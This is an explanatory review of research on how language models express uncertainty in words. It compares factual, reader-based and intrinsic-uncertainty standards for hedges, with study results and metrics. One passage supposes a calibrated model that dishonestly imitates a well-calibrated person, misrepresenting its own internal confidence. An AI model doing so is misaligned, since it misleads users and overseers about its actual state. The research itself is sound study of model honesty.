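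A lower threshold would probably have kept more correct answers confident but let in more errors. The right balance depends on the use. Mielke and colleagues suggest openly admitting ignorance in sensitive settings and answering more boldly in casual chat, where a silly mistake does little harm. But their paper reports the outcome at only one pair of thresholds. Yona and colleagues advise against judging a method by a single operating point, and recommend plotting how much useful information it sacrifices at each error rate. Most of the data for such a plot already exists, because annotators labelled the retrained model's replies to every test question under all three tokens. With the calibrator's scores, a researcher could work out the result for any other threshold without collecting new labels.

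## Should the words match the facts, the model's own uncertainty or the reader's judgement?

Mielke and colleagues judged BlenderBot's tone against the facts, so a confident tone suited an answer only if the answer was likely to be true. Later researchers have also judged hedges by what readers conclude from them and by how consistently the model gives the same answer. If someone asks a chatbot when Barack Obama was born and it replies, "I think it was 1961," the year is correct, but whether "I think" belongs there depends on which of these standards we apply.

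### The facts

One answer can't show whether a chatbot meets the factual standard. A researcher would have to collect all the answers that the chatbot begins with "I think" and count how many are true. The phrase is appropriate if about two thirds of them are true, but if nearly all are, the chatbot hedges too much.

BlenderBot needed a separate calibrator to set its tone, and Mielke and colleagues suggested building calibration into the chatbot itself. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did something close to this by fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to follow each answer with its confidence, such as "61%". They tested it on arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from people's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help.

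The training set had about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. Each came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question. An easy question of a hard type therefore got a label that was too low, a flaw the researchers accepted.

They then tested GPT-3 on two new sets of questions. One covered multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 did much better on the second set, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, compared with 21% in training. To stay calibrated, it had to become more confident on questions unlike its training questions. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence (the Brier score, in percent), where lower is better.

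| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the fine-tuned GPT-3 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave to the text of its answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True" after fine-tuning to judge answers | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One fixed confidence, chosen on the training questions | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Always 50% (calculated here for comparison) | 25.0 | 25.0 |

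Stated confidence did best on the first set, though only a little better than always saying 50%. On the second set, it did no better than always giving the same number. Another comparison in the paper lists 29.0 and 12.7 for fine-tuned stated confidence, which would make the first result poor and the second fairly good. GPT-3 did stay somewhat calibrated on new questions, but how much is unclear from these figures.

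Lin and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had previously shown a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They do not cite the preprint by Mielke and colleagues, which had been online since December 2020. The claim is easier to defend in a narrower sense, because GPT-3 produced both the answer and the confidence without a separate calibrator. But BlenderBot, the model Mielke and colleagues used, came closer to natural language in that it expressed doubt through ordinary hedges within a reply. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to use words instead of numbers, they chose arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan", "tom") because these worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". A reader would have needed a key to know how much confidence each name expressed.

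The same paper defines an honest model as one that can put everything it represents internally into words and does not misrepresent its internal states. A calibrated model can be dishonest by this definition if it imitates a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. It might answer "I think it was 1961" because such a person would, even if its own computations left almost no doubt about the year.

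Lin and colleagues consider this unlikely for GPT-3 because its calibration carried over to new kinds of question. That evidence is indirect, since the training labels were accuracy rates and contained no information about GPT-3's internal states. Miao and Ungar later found that stated confidence and accuracy are largely separate inside several small models, which is another reason for caution.

### The reader's judgement

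A hedge can match the facts on average and still mislead readers who take it to mean something else. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore define calibration by the forecasts readers make. They credit Mielke and colleagues with establishing linguistic calibration for single claims, and extend the idea to whole paragraphs.

Under one definition, a person reads a model's text z, later faces a related question x, and makes a forecast f(x, z) that gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. "I think it was 1961" meets this standard if people who read such answers are then about as confident as they are accurate, which depends on the reader as well as the text.

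This definition also provides a reward for training, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer y:

R = ln f(x, z)_y

This reward is the negative of the NLL score that Mielke and colleagues used for their calibrator, applied to the reader's forecast. "It was 1961" gets a slightly higher reward than "I think it was 1961" if the year is right, but a much lower one if it is wrong. For a claim that is true with probability p, the average reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), where q is the reader's confidence in the claim. This average is highest when q equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both reduce it.

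Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a larger model merge them into a summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". They then used reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward. A trained program made the reader's forecasts, because human forecasts would have been too expensive.

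On TriviaQA, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a Llama model trained only for factual accuracy, and accuracy was as good or better. Simulated readers' forecasts were also better calibrated on science and biomedical questions. A separate check of individual claims found a similar improvement in biographies, which the model had not trained on. The model's calibration error was comparable to that of several GPT-4 setups, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

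The readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, which real readers don't do. A model can also be well calibrated on average and still hedge badly in individual cases. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer born in South Africa, the trained model is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". The doubt is appropriate, but a reader who assumed one of those countries was correct would be wrong.

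Readers also differ in how much confidence they infer from the same statement. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent the confidence a statement conveys as a distribution of the probabilities different readers would infer from it. They use a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β set its average, α/(α + β), and its concentration, α + β. If "I think it was 1961" has an average of 0.7 and a high concentration, most readers infer a probability of roughly 70%. If the average is the same but the concentration is low, some readers infer near certainty and others serious doubt, so no single percentage describes the phrase well.

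Yeh and colleagues' system estimates confidence in an answer, corrects the average using past accuracy, and looks up hedges that convey a similar distribution. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This resembles Mielke and colleagues' calibrator-controlled chatbot, which the paper does not cite. Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions. When they based the confidence estimate on agreement among 20 sampled answers, calibration error fell by 45% to 59%.

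The readers in these tests were three small language models, each rating every answer three times. Yeh and colleagues checked the ratings against human annotations, but the spread of the distribution still reflects disagreement among models. The system also corrects only the average and does not search for wording that readers would interpret more uniformly.

### The model's own uncertainty

Both standards so far depend on the truth, which a model may be unable to check. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed comparing the wording with the model's intrinsic uncertainty instead. They contrast this with the factual approach, citing Mielke and colleagues as an example.

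To measure intrinsic uncertainty, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. Confidence is 1 minus that share. Another language model then rates how likely the original answer sounds from its wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is

1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

where dec(A) is how sure assertion A sounds, conf(A) is the model's confidence in it, and n is the number of assertions.

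Suppose that "I think it was 1961" sounds 65% sure. If 12 of the 20 new answers agree on 1961 and 8 give other years, confidence is 0.60 and the response scores 0.95. If all 20 agree, confidence is 1 and the score falls to 0.65, because the wording understates the chatbot's confidence. Neither score depends on the year Obama was actually born.

To compare models, the researchers sort responses into ten bins by confidence and average faithfulness across the bins, giving each bin equal weight. On this measure, called cMFG, perfect faithfulness scores 1 and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Such a model's dec is always 1, so each response's faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the equally weighted bins.

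The GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they never hedged. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and sounded sure when their answers kept changing. These scores are rough, because Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that the 2024 method of rating wording had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their revised version.

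In 2026, Yona and colleagues restated the goal in terms a user could act on: "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this is achievable even if no model can perfectly separate its true answers from its false ones, because the model already contains the information needed to choose the hedge. On their measure of this match, current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) report similar results on a revised version of the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Even with prompts designed to produce faithful hedges, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

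Training has achieved more than prompting. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. They measured how often each answer conflicted with the others, chose a matching hedge, and had another model work it into the sentence. Fine-tuning on these hedged answers raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, compared with 0.58 for prompting alone. The trained model scored almost as well on Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77).

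A hedge can match the model's uncertainty numerically and still mislead the reader. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was the model's best guess, to which it assigned a low probability, but most people would read the sentence as a denial that he was the director.

### Can a faithful answer be confidently false?

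If a chatbot says "It was 1962" every time someone asks when Obama was born, it gets a perfect faithfulness score for answering without a hedge. Adding "I think" would lower the score, even though it would help the reader, because the correct year is 1961.

Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that faithful wording can reveal only the uncertainty a model has and that fixing the remaining errors requires more knowledge, so they see faithful hedging and efforts to make models more knowledgeable as complementary. They compare a good model to a doctor who is sometimes wrong but whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

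The reply is convincing about honesty but less so about what readers need. Some confident mistakes are predictable from past performance, even when a chatbot gives the same answer each time it is asked. For example, a developer might find that such consistent answers about birth years are right only 80% of the time. Under factual calibration, the developer would use that record to make the chatbot sound less sure, which the faithful standard would treat as an error.

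Experiments also suggest that trying to align a model's confidence with its accuracy can make its words less faithful to its own uncertainty. In the *MetaFaith* study, Liu and colleagues tested two methods with this aim. On PopQA, the faithfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.59 to 0.11 with one and to 0.23 with the other. A third method, temperature scaling, had mixed effects across models and question sets, so the conflict is not inevitable.

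Estimates of a model's own uncertainty can differ with the method used. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated it in three ways from long chains of reasoning. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Some of the gap may come from how each method scales its scores, but a hedge that matched one estimate could fail to match another. They also found that training models to reason did not by itself make their wording more faithful to their uncertainty.

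Even if a chatbot uses "I think" in its own way, a reader who had learned what it meant in trivia answers could not safely apply that meaning to mathematics. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how consistently 13 models used hedges across 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence when using it on one set of questions, then used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the hedge again. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one.

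### Current policy and measurement

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says they should be honest and transparent. Of the three standards, faithful uncertainty is the closest to honesty as Lin and colleagues used the word, because it concerns whether a model represents its own state accurately. But a general commitment to honesty does not settle how a chatbot should word an answer it gives consistently when its past record suggests the answer may be wrong.

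Published comparisons of current models often measure instead whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. Yona and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions, most leading models rarely decline and make many errors as a result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate is 100% for a model that guesses on all of those questions and zero for one that declines them all.

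These rates distinguish answering from abstaining, but they don't measure hedging, which is a third option. If the year is wrong, "It was definitely 1962" and "I think it was 1962, but please check" both count as guesses, because the model could have declined to answer. A model's rate would therefore be the same whether it hedged all of its wrong guesses or none. The rates also leave out correct answers, so they can't show whether a model hedges needlessly when it is right.
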